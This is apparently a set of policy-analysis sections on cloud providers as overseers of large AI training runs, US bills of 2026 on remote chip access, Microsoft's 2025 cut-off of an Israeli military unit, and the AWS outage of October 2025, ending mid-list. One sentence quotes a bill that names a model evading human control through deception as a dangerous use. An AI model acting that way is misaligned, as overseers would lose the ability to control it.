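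As a **verifier**, the provider compares what a customer says with its own measurements. If a developer says it used its compute to train several small models, none large enough to report, the provider can check whether the machines worked in separate groups or together on one job. Before releasing the machines, it could also ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. The draft rule required providers to verify only foreign customers' identities. Biden's order required American developers to report the results of safety tests, but provided no way to check them. Heim and colleagues think the Defense Production Act would not have filled the gap, because a power to request information does not amount to a system of continuing checks.

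As an **enforcer**, the provider refuses, slows or cuts off a customer's access to compute. Cutting off an account is technically easy, and providers already do it to customers who don't pay. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it. A provider can act under its own terms of service, without a government order. The draft rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts, but only for foreigners with a pattern of malicious cyber activity or for countries with a significant number of such users. It would not have given the Secretary power over American customers, or power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later.

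Even the power to restrict accounts would have worked slowly. According to AGORA's text, providers would not have had to carry out a restriction until 180 days after the Secretary's decision. A large training run can finish in less time than that, so the power could not have interrupted a run in progress, though it might have kept a known offender from coming back.

Heim and colleagues would add formal rules on when a developer may be denied compute, a channel between providers and regulators, and an appeals process. These safeguards matter most when a provider acts as an enforcer, because wrongly cutting off a customer may do irreversible damage, while an error in record keeping can be corrected.

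### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider has a good deal of information about a customer even if it never opens the customer's files. The table summarises the assessment by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Information | What it can show | Do providers have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
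| Type and number of chips, and how they connect | Whether a large training run is possible | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working | Some do | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between machines | Whether they share one job, and what kind | Some do | Yes, at some cost in efficiency |
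| Activity of chips and their memory | Steady work, typical of training, or variable work | Some do, but rarely for bare metal | Yes, at some cost in efficiency |
| Code and training data | What the model is and what it learns from | No | Does not apply |

The size of a job is the easiest thing to determine, because a customer cannot use 25,000 chips while paying for 5,000. But the bill gives only an upper limit, because rented chips may sit idle or be split among several jobs. Measurements from the machines, such as the number of calculations completed, give a more accurate figure.

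The kind of work is harder to determine. Scientists and film studios also use AI chips, and a company that serves a popular chatbot may rent as many as one that is training a model. Internet traffic and the pattern of work on the chips both help to distinguish training a model from serving one. During a training run, thousands of chips work steadily and exchange data in regular patterns, while the load on a model that answers users rises and falls with demand. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One group used a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

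That result may not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of machine, and nobody was trying to fool them. A 5% error rate would also produce mostly false alarms when reportable runs are rare. If ten of 1,000 jobs were reportable and the software misclassified 5% of each group, it would find nine or ten of the real cases and raise about 50 false alarms. To reduce false alarms, Heim and colleagues propose that the provider first discard every job too small to matter, then ask the remaining customers what they are doing and use the software to test their answers. The provider would investigate further where useful, especially where the software was unsure.

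How reliably a provider can identify a customer depends on how much effort it makes. A name and a credit card number prove little, and a hostile government could rent the machines through a respectable-looking company. A provider could investigate the few customers large enough to train a frontier model the way banks investigate high-risk clients, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. It could not do this for millions of small accounts.

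Some newer chips may eventually offer a way to check a customer's training data or safety tests without reading its files. They can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the cloud provider can't read. The chip can then certify one fact about the program, such as which test it ran, and keep the rest secret. Developers might one day use this to prove compliance, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for large training runs.

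Whatever its methods, a provider sees only the part of a training run that takes place on its own machines.

### Working out the threshold

Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations as its initial dividing line for large models. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation) and by the time gives the number of operations in a run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. For 25,000 of them at 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

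25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Under Egan and Heim's warning levels, the provider would get the first alert on day 58 and the second on day 93. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only 29 days.

The result depends heavily on utilisation, which the customer's bill does not show. At 30% utilisation, the same 25,000 chips would take 154 days. A provider that assumed the chips always ran at full speed would count 10²⁶ operations after only 46 days, but at 40% utilisation the actual total would be 4 × 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues give an example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would have reached the threshold.

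Another question is which computing use to count toward the threshold. Developers try out many designs before the final run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what the finished model required. A provider that added up everything a customer rented could therefore flag a company whose largest model took only a quarter of the threshold. If it counted only the final run, it would have to rely more on the customer to say which jobs were part of that run.

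The worked example also shows a mismatch between the thresholds for reporting models and clusters in Biden's order. The 25,000 chips have a combined top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a quarter of the level at which the owner had to report a cluster, but they could produce a reportable model in four months.

A threshold can also make structuring harder. Heim and colleagues point out that each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer who wanted to train the next one unnoticed would have to split the work among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips. Splitting a run also slows it down. The argument doesn't hold for a developer satisfied with a model just over the threshold, who might need only two providers.

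Fixed thresholds become less useful over time because training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 5 × 10²⁵ two years later. It would be just as capable and dangerous, but companies would no longer have to report it. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep increasing their spending, so more of their ordinary work crosses the threshold, which can include models that no longer worry anyone. The 25,000 chips in the example equal only about 1.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

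Developers' growing use of compute after pre-training creates another difficulty. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Developers then improve it, for example by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the right answers, and this later training has used more and more compute. They can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. The draft rule defined training to include the later stage, but the only compute test in the rule was the amount used in pre-training. The definition did not cover compute used to answer questions. A customer could also download a model with public weights and train it further, and the provider would then see only the additional compute, not the compute used to train the original.

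Egan and Heim expected some of this and wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly, lowering it as methods improved or raising it if society became better at handling the risks. The draft rule allowed such updates. But compute would still have been an indirect measure of danger, and officials could not have determined what a model could do from an updated threshold. A compute threshold is most useful for deciding which few customers deserve a closer look.

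### Objections and replies

Cloud customers expect their provider not to look into their business. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group of internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the rule's effects on national security and on people and companies with sensitive data. Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can judge the size and probable type of a job from records it mostly has already, and that privacy law protects individuals much more than companies. This is a good answer for chip-hours but a weaker one for identity, because the reports would have included owners' names, their payment details and the addresses from which they logged in. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the customer's own government,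 if that country is an ally, and that government would then share some of the information with Washington.

People disagree about the cost partly because they have different schemes in mind. Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime, much of it on checking customers. Egan and Heim expect a far smaller burden, because their proposal would affect only a few very large customers and the providers able to serve them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $139 million, and a customer spending that much can afford the cost of some paperwork. But the draft rule also required identity checks on every foreign account, including small ones, and most of the expense would have come from those checks. Because the department put both duties into one rule, objections to the identity checks also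 counted against the narrower duty to report large training runs.

Critics also doubted that the checks would work. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective. Some companies had said as early as 2021 that skilled hackers would get past any identity check. That is a serious problem for a rule aimed at hackers, who need only one server and a stolen credit card. It is less serious for large training runs, because renting 25,000 connected chips for four months requires speaking to a salesperson.

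Foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. American companies would then lose business, and American officials could no longer monitor the customers they most wanted to watch. In the short term, these customers had few alternatives because American companies dominated the market. For the longer term, both papers propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues also consider selling advanced chips only to countries that join. They admit that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies made the best chips. Some governments might also keep their rules loose to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes.

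For developers that own their data centres, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections and rules like those for industrial companies that run their own banks. Biden's order had simply required these developers to report their own models and clusters, but the repeal removed that requirement too.

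## Bills in the US Congress in 2026 on renting AI chips remotely

American law restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips over the internet. Two bills before Congress in 2026 addressed this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of controlled technology, and the Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspicious customers to the department. Neither had become law by early December, but the department narrowed the gap with a regulation in November.

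### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Its rules date from a time when exporting meant shipping something. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity over a network was outside those rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that if a customer used rented machines to create controlled technology and then sent it abroad, the customer, not the provider, was the exporter, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The 2014 opinion added that letting foreigners use software in the cloud without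 downloading it does not count as exporting it.

Remote access to AI chips mattered much more once the United States began restricting the chips in 2022, because a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia or Virginia. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. Its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. The calculation implies that Chinese companies have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of their own, close to Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5% of the world's total.

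BIS already had partial remedies. In 2025 it warned that giving Chinese companies access to chips for training AI could require a licence if the model might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Baker McKenzie notes. But a provider usually cannot tell what a model is for. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required the buyer, under some chip licences, to screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These conditions applied only when someone sought a licence to export chips.

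### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November 2026, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) still reported only the House's passage of the bill. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

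The bill would add remote access to the activities the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act already covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS would have to write regulations setting out which items and customers need a licence, and how it would judge applications, before it could penalise violations as it does for physical exports. The bill itself would not ban any customer.

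The House's *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would give BIS much more power than the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud computing | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Technology | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
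| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Risk to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

Even a supporter of the House bill, Representative Michael Baumgartner, confused it with the Senate version. He said in the House debate that the bill covered foreign persons of concern from four countries, which is the Senate's definition. Under the House text, BIS could require a licence for a customer in Norway, for example, if the Secretary of Commerce found a serious risk.

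The Senate text's examples of dangerous uses include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or one that evades human control through deception. Often nobody knows whether a model can do these things until training ends. If the wording "has demonstrated" means that a particular customer must already have produced such a model, the licence requirement would come too late. BIS might instead read the phrase as covering a whole type of use once there has been one bad case, which would make the power more practical.

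The Senate text also applies only to access from outside the United States, so a Chinese company's office in California could rent machines in Virginia without being covered.

### Why managed platforms matter

IAPS's main criticism of the Senate text is that it covers rented infrastructure but not managed platforms, where the provider also runs much of the software. A customer can train the same model on the same chips with either service, so a customer refused a licence for rented infrastructure could move its training to a managed platform, perhaps at the same provider.

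IAPS recommends adding platform services to the definition, including any managed service on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. This is a sensible change, partly because a provider usually knows more about work on a platform it manages than about work on bare machines. The Senate text would require licences for bare machines but not for managed platforms, where the provider could tell BIS more about the job.

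Adding software as a service is a bigger step because an AI model used through a website is software running on somebody else's computer, so BIS could gain clear authority over who abroad may use American models. The House text seems to go that far already. IAPS points to a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter did not make clear whether remote use counted as an export, but Anthropic shut off access. IAPS wants Congress to say what BIS may control, so that officials do not have to stretch powers meant for something else, and does not think the episode is a reason to leave software out of the bill.

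### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, before the Senate had acted. The rule still does not define renting as an export. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. If a centre abroad starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

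Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this roughly by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it rates about 16,000, and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Even at that 8-bit speed, 750 chips at 40% utilisation would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order would have made a training run reportable. The rule therefore applies to customers with far too few chips to train a frontier model.

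An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because BIS combines data centres that are networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Operators also have to investigate who owns their customers. The rule has brought back a form of know-your-customer duty, but only for some data centres and only for export control.

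Even with the rule in place, there is still a reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The rule applies when chips move to another country or their use there changes, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese customer who rents machines in the United States. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote access without entirely overturning it. A later administration could also withdraw the rule, as this one withdrew Biden's framework for chip exports. The bill would put the power to control remote access into statute, although BIS would still decide how much of that power to use.

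### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department if they suspect customers linked to US adversaries are misusing their services. The sponsors say providers need this permission because existing law bars them from giving customers' content or records to the government.

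That description fits the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which applies to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. These companies generally may not volunteer a customer's records to the government, although they may share records other than the content of communications with private companies. Exceptions include cases where the customer consents, somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, or the provider needs to protect its own rights or property. The government can demand records with a subpoena, court order or warrant, but it first has to know whom to ask about. If a provider notices that an unknown company has kept 5,000 chips busy for two months, it may not be free to report this, even though the report could start an investigation.

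The case for oversight through the cloud relies on providers already holding useful records, but the Cloud Security Act shows that they may not be allowed to share them. Compulsory reporting would probably need its own exception to the 1986 law, at least for American customers.

Permission to report is also much weaker than a duty. A provider may lose a customer's business by reporting it, and breaks no rule by keeping quiet. American banks reported little even under a legal duty until regulators began to enforce it, and there is no obvious reason to expect more from cloud providers under a voluntary scheme. The sponsors describe the bill differently. Gottheimer says it gives companies "legal clarity", whereas Moolenaar says it "will require them to protect their products" by verifying users' identities. The reporting provision they described is voluntary.

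A law that invites providers to come forward would be of little help when the provider is itself under suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In a case like this, officials need information from the chip seller, on-site inspections or the authorities of another country.

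### Denying access or learning about training

The 2024 draft rule and the 2026 bills both concern foreign customers of cloud providers, but their aims differ. The draft rule would have let a foreign customer train a large model as long as the provider reported it. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to stop certain customers from accessing the chips at all. Representative Bill Huizenga stated the principle in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

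Licensing would produce some information as a by-product. Applications might have to name the customer and its owners, and BIS could attach conditions, as it did in January with the lists of remote users. But all of this would concern foreigners. If OpenAI trained a model on Microsoft's machines in the United States, or Google trained one in its own data centres there, neither bill would require anyone to tell the government how large the run was or when it began. Even the broad House text, which might let BIS decide which foreigners can use a finished American model, would not require American companies to tell officials what they were training.

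Refusing Chinese customers can reduce what officials know. An American provider can monitor a rented chip and switch it off, which is partly why Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers. It can do neither once a customer moves to Huawei chips in China. Supporters of denial can reply that the ability to monitor has little value if nobody is required to use it, and that 670,000 chips are a lot to concede for information that the government does not currently receive. Whether to deny access depends largely on how soon China could replace the rented chips with its own.

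### Objections from industry and on privacy

Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on nearly twenty years of official advice that selling computing power is not an export. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt those systems and would call for more customer checks and transaction records. Latham & Watkins advises cloud customers to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending, which would amount to an outage for a business that runs entirely on rented machines.

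The House definition of remote access also includes access on a "negligent" basis, but does not make clear whether this means negligence by the customer or the provider. The bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability, but a careless provider might face civil penalties. The i2Coalition raised a related objection to the 2024 draft rule, arguing that the rule did not account for the limits on what providers can find out about customers and set no workable standard for which transactions to report. The coalition wanted the industry to develop anti-abuse programmes before the rule took effect.

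The sponsors answer that the present rules are inconsistent. Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) argues that possessing a chip and using it remotely should face equivalent scrutiny where national security is at risk. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) adds that closing the gap requires making providers check who their customers are. The bill imposes no such duty, but BIS could hardly enforce a licence requirement without one.

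The Senate text addresses some of the industry's concerns. It covers fewer services and customers, and would require the Commerce Secretary to report within a year on how to protect licence applicants' privacy and keep their costs down. The Secretary would also have to tell Congress how planned regulations might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. Under the House text, the Secretary would have to report only on their effect on the economy in general.

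Privacy is a more serious issue for the Cloud Security Act. The 1986 law generally requires officials to use a legal process to get a customer's records, and voluntary reports would bypass that process. A provider could be wrong about a customer's links to China, and an innocent company might never learn that the government had received its records. Gottheimer responds that the bill is about "bad actors" who use American cloud services to threaten national security. His response would be more reassuring if the bill let providers report only basic facts, such as the customer's name and chip-hours, and required a court order before they handed over any content.

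## Microsoft's withdrawal of cloud services from an Israeli military unit, 2025

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli military. It acted under its own terms of service, after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure. Most American proposals for oversight through the cloud have never taken effect, so this case is some of the best available evidence of what a hyperscaler does when it investigates a powerful customer.

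### The press reports and two reviews

The customer was the Israel Ministry of Defense, and the unit was Unit 8200, a signals intelligence service comparable to the US National Security Agency. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it then compared with the output of its own AI targeting systems. The Associated Press later summarised these findings in *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

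Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm. In a statement on May 15, Microsoft (2025) said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in other providers' clouds.

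On August 6, the Guardian and two partner outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific account. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reports that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of calls to a separate area of Azure, and that engineers from both organisations had worked on the project since the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021.

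According to the documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft told the journalists that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that its leaders had not supported such a project. The Israeli military said that it followed international law and worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. The military later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry Azure cloud services.

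On August 15, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft announced the cut-off on September 25, before the review had finished.

### Where the evidence came from

Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, explained the decision in a message to employees that the company also made public, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the investigators used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and never opened the ministry's files. Smith credited the Guardian, whose outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

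| Question | Journalists' findings | Microsoft's published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ministry store data in the Netherlands? | Yes, 11,500 terabytes for the whole military | Yes, amount not given |
| Did it use Microsoft's AI services? | Yes, including for translation | Yes |
| Did the data include civilians' phone calls? | Yes, according to sources and documents | None, and Microsoft did not open the files |
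| What did the military do with the calls? | Planned airstrikes and arrests, according to intelligence sources | None |

Microsoft's role was closest to that of a verifier, one of the four roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, and it could perform only part of that role. Its review in May, which also relied on staff and documents, found no breach. By September the company had an allegation that named a unit, a country and a type of file. The bill for thousands of terabytes of audio may look much the same as the bill for a broadcaster's archive. Microsoft's records could support a tip about what the data was, but they probably would not have raised suspicion on their own.

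Some people at Microsoft may have known more than its headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

In May 2026, Israeli newspapers reported that the head of that subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an internal investigation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* says the investigators looked at other military units too, and at whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also describes doubts about the branch's reports to global management. Microsoft confirmed the departure but declined to comment on the reasons.

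If these accounts are right, a reporting rule for cloud providers could fail if a provider's local sales team, which may have the most to lose from a report, does not pass on what it knows. A duty that depends on a provider's "knowledge", as in the 2024 US draft rule, needs to specify whether the company is responsible for what that team knows.

### What Microsoft cut off and what continued

Microsoft ended certain subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services, but did not publish a list or name the unit. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept selling software, professional services and other Azure services to Israel's defence ministry. The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to the Associated Press, and Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the same work from moving to one of them. Hossam Nasr, an organiser with the protest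 group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said the vast majority of the contract remained in place.

The cut-off came 50 days after the August article, and the unit moved data out in the meantime. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes were hastily moved out of the Dutch data centre after publication. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the military responded to questions. A single connection of 100 gigabits per second, running at full speed, could carry that much data in about a week.

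Military officials said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing, Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the decision was not harming operations. The military had an interest in playing down the effect, but the claim is plausible if the recordings were already elsewhere. +972 Magazine's sources said that the unit had turned to Azure because military servers could not hold so much data, so it probably still needed an outside provider.

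By May 2026, according to estimates in Globes, defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Microsoft seems to have lost much more business from the dispute than from the original cut-off.

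### Microsoft's final account

Microsoft published its conclusions later in 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and announces work in five areas:

- stricter human rights checks before the company signs contracts related to national security;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
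- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security when circumstances change;
- more guidance for employees on those policies and on when to raise a question;
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The new checks and the reporting channel address real weaknesses in this case, because Microsoft's engineers had worked on the project for years. The review of clearances may matter too, if employees with clearances know things about a customer that they are not allowed to tell headquarters. But none of the five changes would let Microsoft see more of what customers do on its machines, and none creates an outside body to review its decisions.

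Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the review's factual findings. The summary covers them in a few sentences. It confirms the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services, but omits how much data the ministry stored and whether it included phone calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) also criticises the summary for leaving out the departures at Microsoft Israel.

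### The limits of enforcement by one provider

Microsoft showed that a hyperscaler can restrict a government customer without an order from another government. It did so under heavy pressure from employees, who had disrupted its events, and from 60 investors, who had asked it to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which is modest for a company of its size. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth many times that, so the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a customer on which much of its own wealth depends.

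A customer can also negotiate protection in advance. Amazon and Google, which hold Israel's main government cloud contract, Nimbus, committed to setting up data centres in Israel to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Globes reports that people in the industry believe the companies' contracts also make it difficult for them to cancel unilaterally. In a 2022 opinion described by +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. If one provider enforces its terms and its rivals have given up the right to do the same, a determined customer will change providers.

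### What carries over to a large training run

Microsoft has not said which AI services it disabled. The only AI service it names among those it sold to the ministry is translation, which uses models that are already trained. The case therefore offers no direct evidence about training, though some of its lessons still apply.

A large training run should be easier to detect than a forbidden use of storage, because a provider can measure the run's size without opening the customer's files or waiting for a leak. A rule based on purpose would be much harder to apply. A provider that had to decide whether a customer intended to use a model for cyberattacks would be in much the same position as Microsoft in May 2025.

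The customer would also find it harder to leave, because continuing the training run would require thousands of connected chips somewhere else, and few providers have that many to spare. Unit 8200 needed mostly storage, which is easier to find. The half-trained model itself would be easy to copy. If it had a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each took up 16 bytes, including the extra data needed to resume training, the whole file would be 16 terabytes, or one five-hundredth of the data that reportedly left the Netherlands.

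To stop a large AI training run, a provider would have to act faster than Microsoft did. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in Biden's order in 29 days. If a newspaper exposed such a run on its first day and the provider took 50 days to respond, as Microsoft did, the response would come three weeks too late. The provider could suspend the job while it investigated, but a mistaken suspension might cost the customer millions of dollars a day.

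### A private decision

Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) presents a letter in which several rights groups called the decision an important step. Amnesty International, one of the groups, wanted Microsoft's words "rapidly translated into meaningful measures". The digital rights group EFF sees the later events at Microsoft Israel as a sign that holding a company to its own human rights standards is possible, "even if incomplete".

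In Israel, Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* warned of a precedent that might lead other companies to see Israel as a liability and cut ties, though rivals might also take the business.

In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, the legal scholar Yotam Berger (2025) argues that a technology company may be one of the few effective outside checks on surveillance, because courts and governments tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime. But a company that can cut off a security agency has great power over public safety, and no settled law governs how it uses that power. It is also unclear where the company should draw the line. Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, should also worry about a government's use of Word or Windows. Berger wants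 companies to publish clear policies and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions.

Microsoft wrote the rule, chose the investigators, judged the evidence and imposed the penalty. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but its process offered no independent appeal to the ministry or to the Palestinians whose calls the unit reportedly recorded. This case supports the formal rules and appeals process that Heim and colleagues propose. Published standards and findings would protect a customer from an arbitrary cut-off. Critics who think Microsoft did too little could also use them to show where it fell short.

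## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB and began to fail too. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but AWS services took about 15 hours to return to normal. Customers of banks, games, messaging apps and AI services lost access in several countries, which makes the outage a clear case of correlated failure. Amazon published a detailed post-incident report three days later.

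### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB stores data that other programs need to look up quickly. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Amazon promises 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and usually keeps that promise. That record helps explain why so many programs, including Amazon's own, rely on DynamoDB.

Programs reach DynamoDB by name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into the numeric addresses of machines. *What is DNS?* (Jacobson, 2025) explains that DynamoDB's servers kept running during the outage, but programs could not find them.

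DynamoDB's domain name points to a large and changing set of load balancers, which pass requests to the database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) says that DynamoDB keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so software has to update them. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. A second program, the DNS Enactor, copies the plan into Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in three availability zones, so that updates continue if one breaks.

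Two of the Enactors got out of order. Suppose that one was working on plan 100 and the other on plan 140:

1. The first Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the Enactor starts work, but unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps issuing new plans. The second Enactor takes plan 140 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140.
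4. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and writes plan 100 over plan 140. It does not repeat its check.
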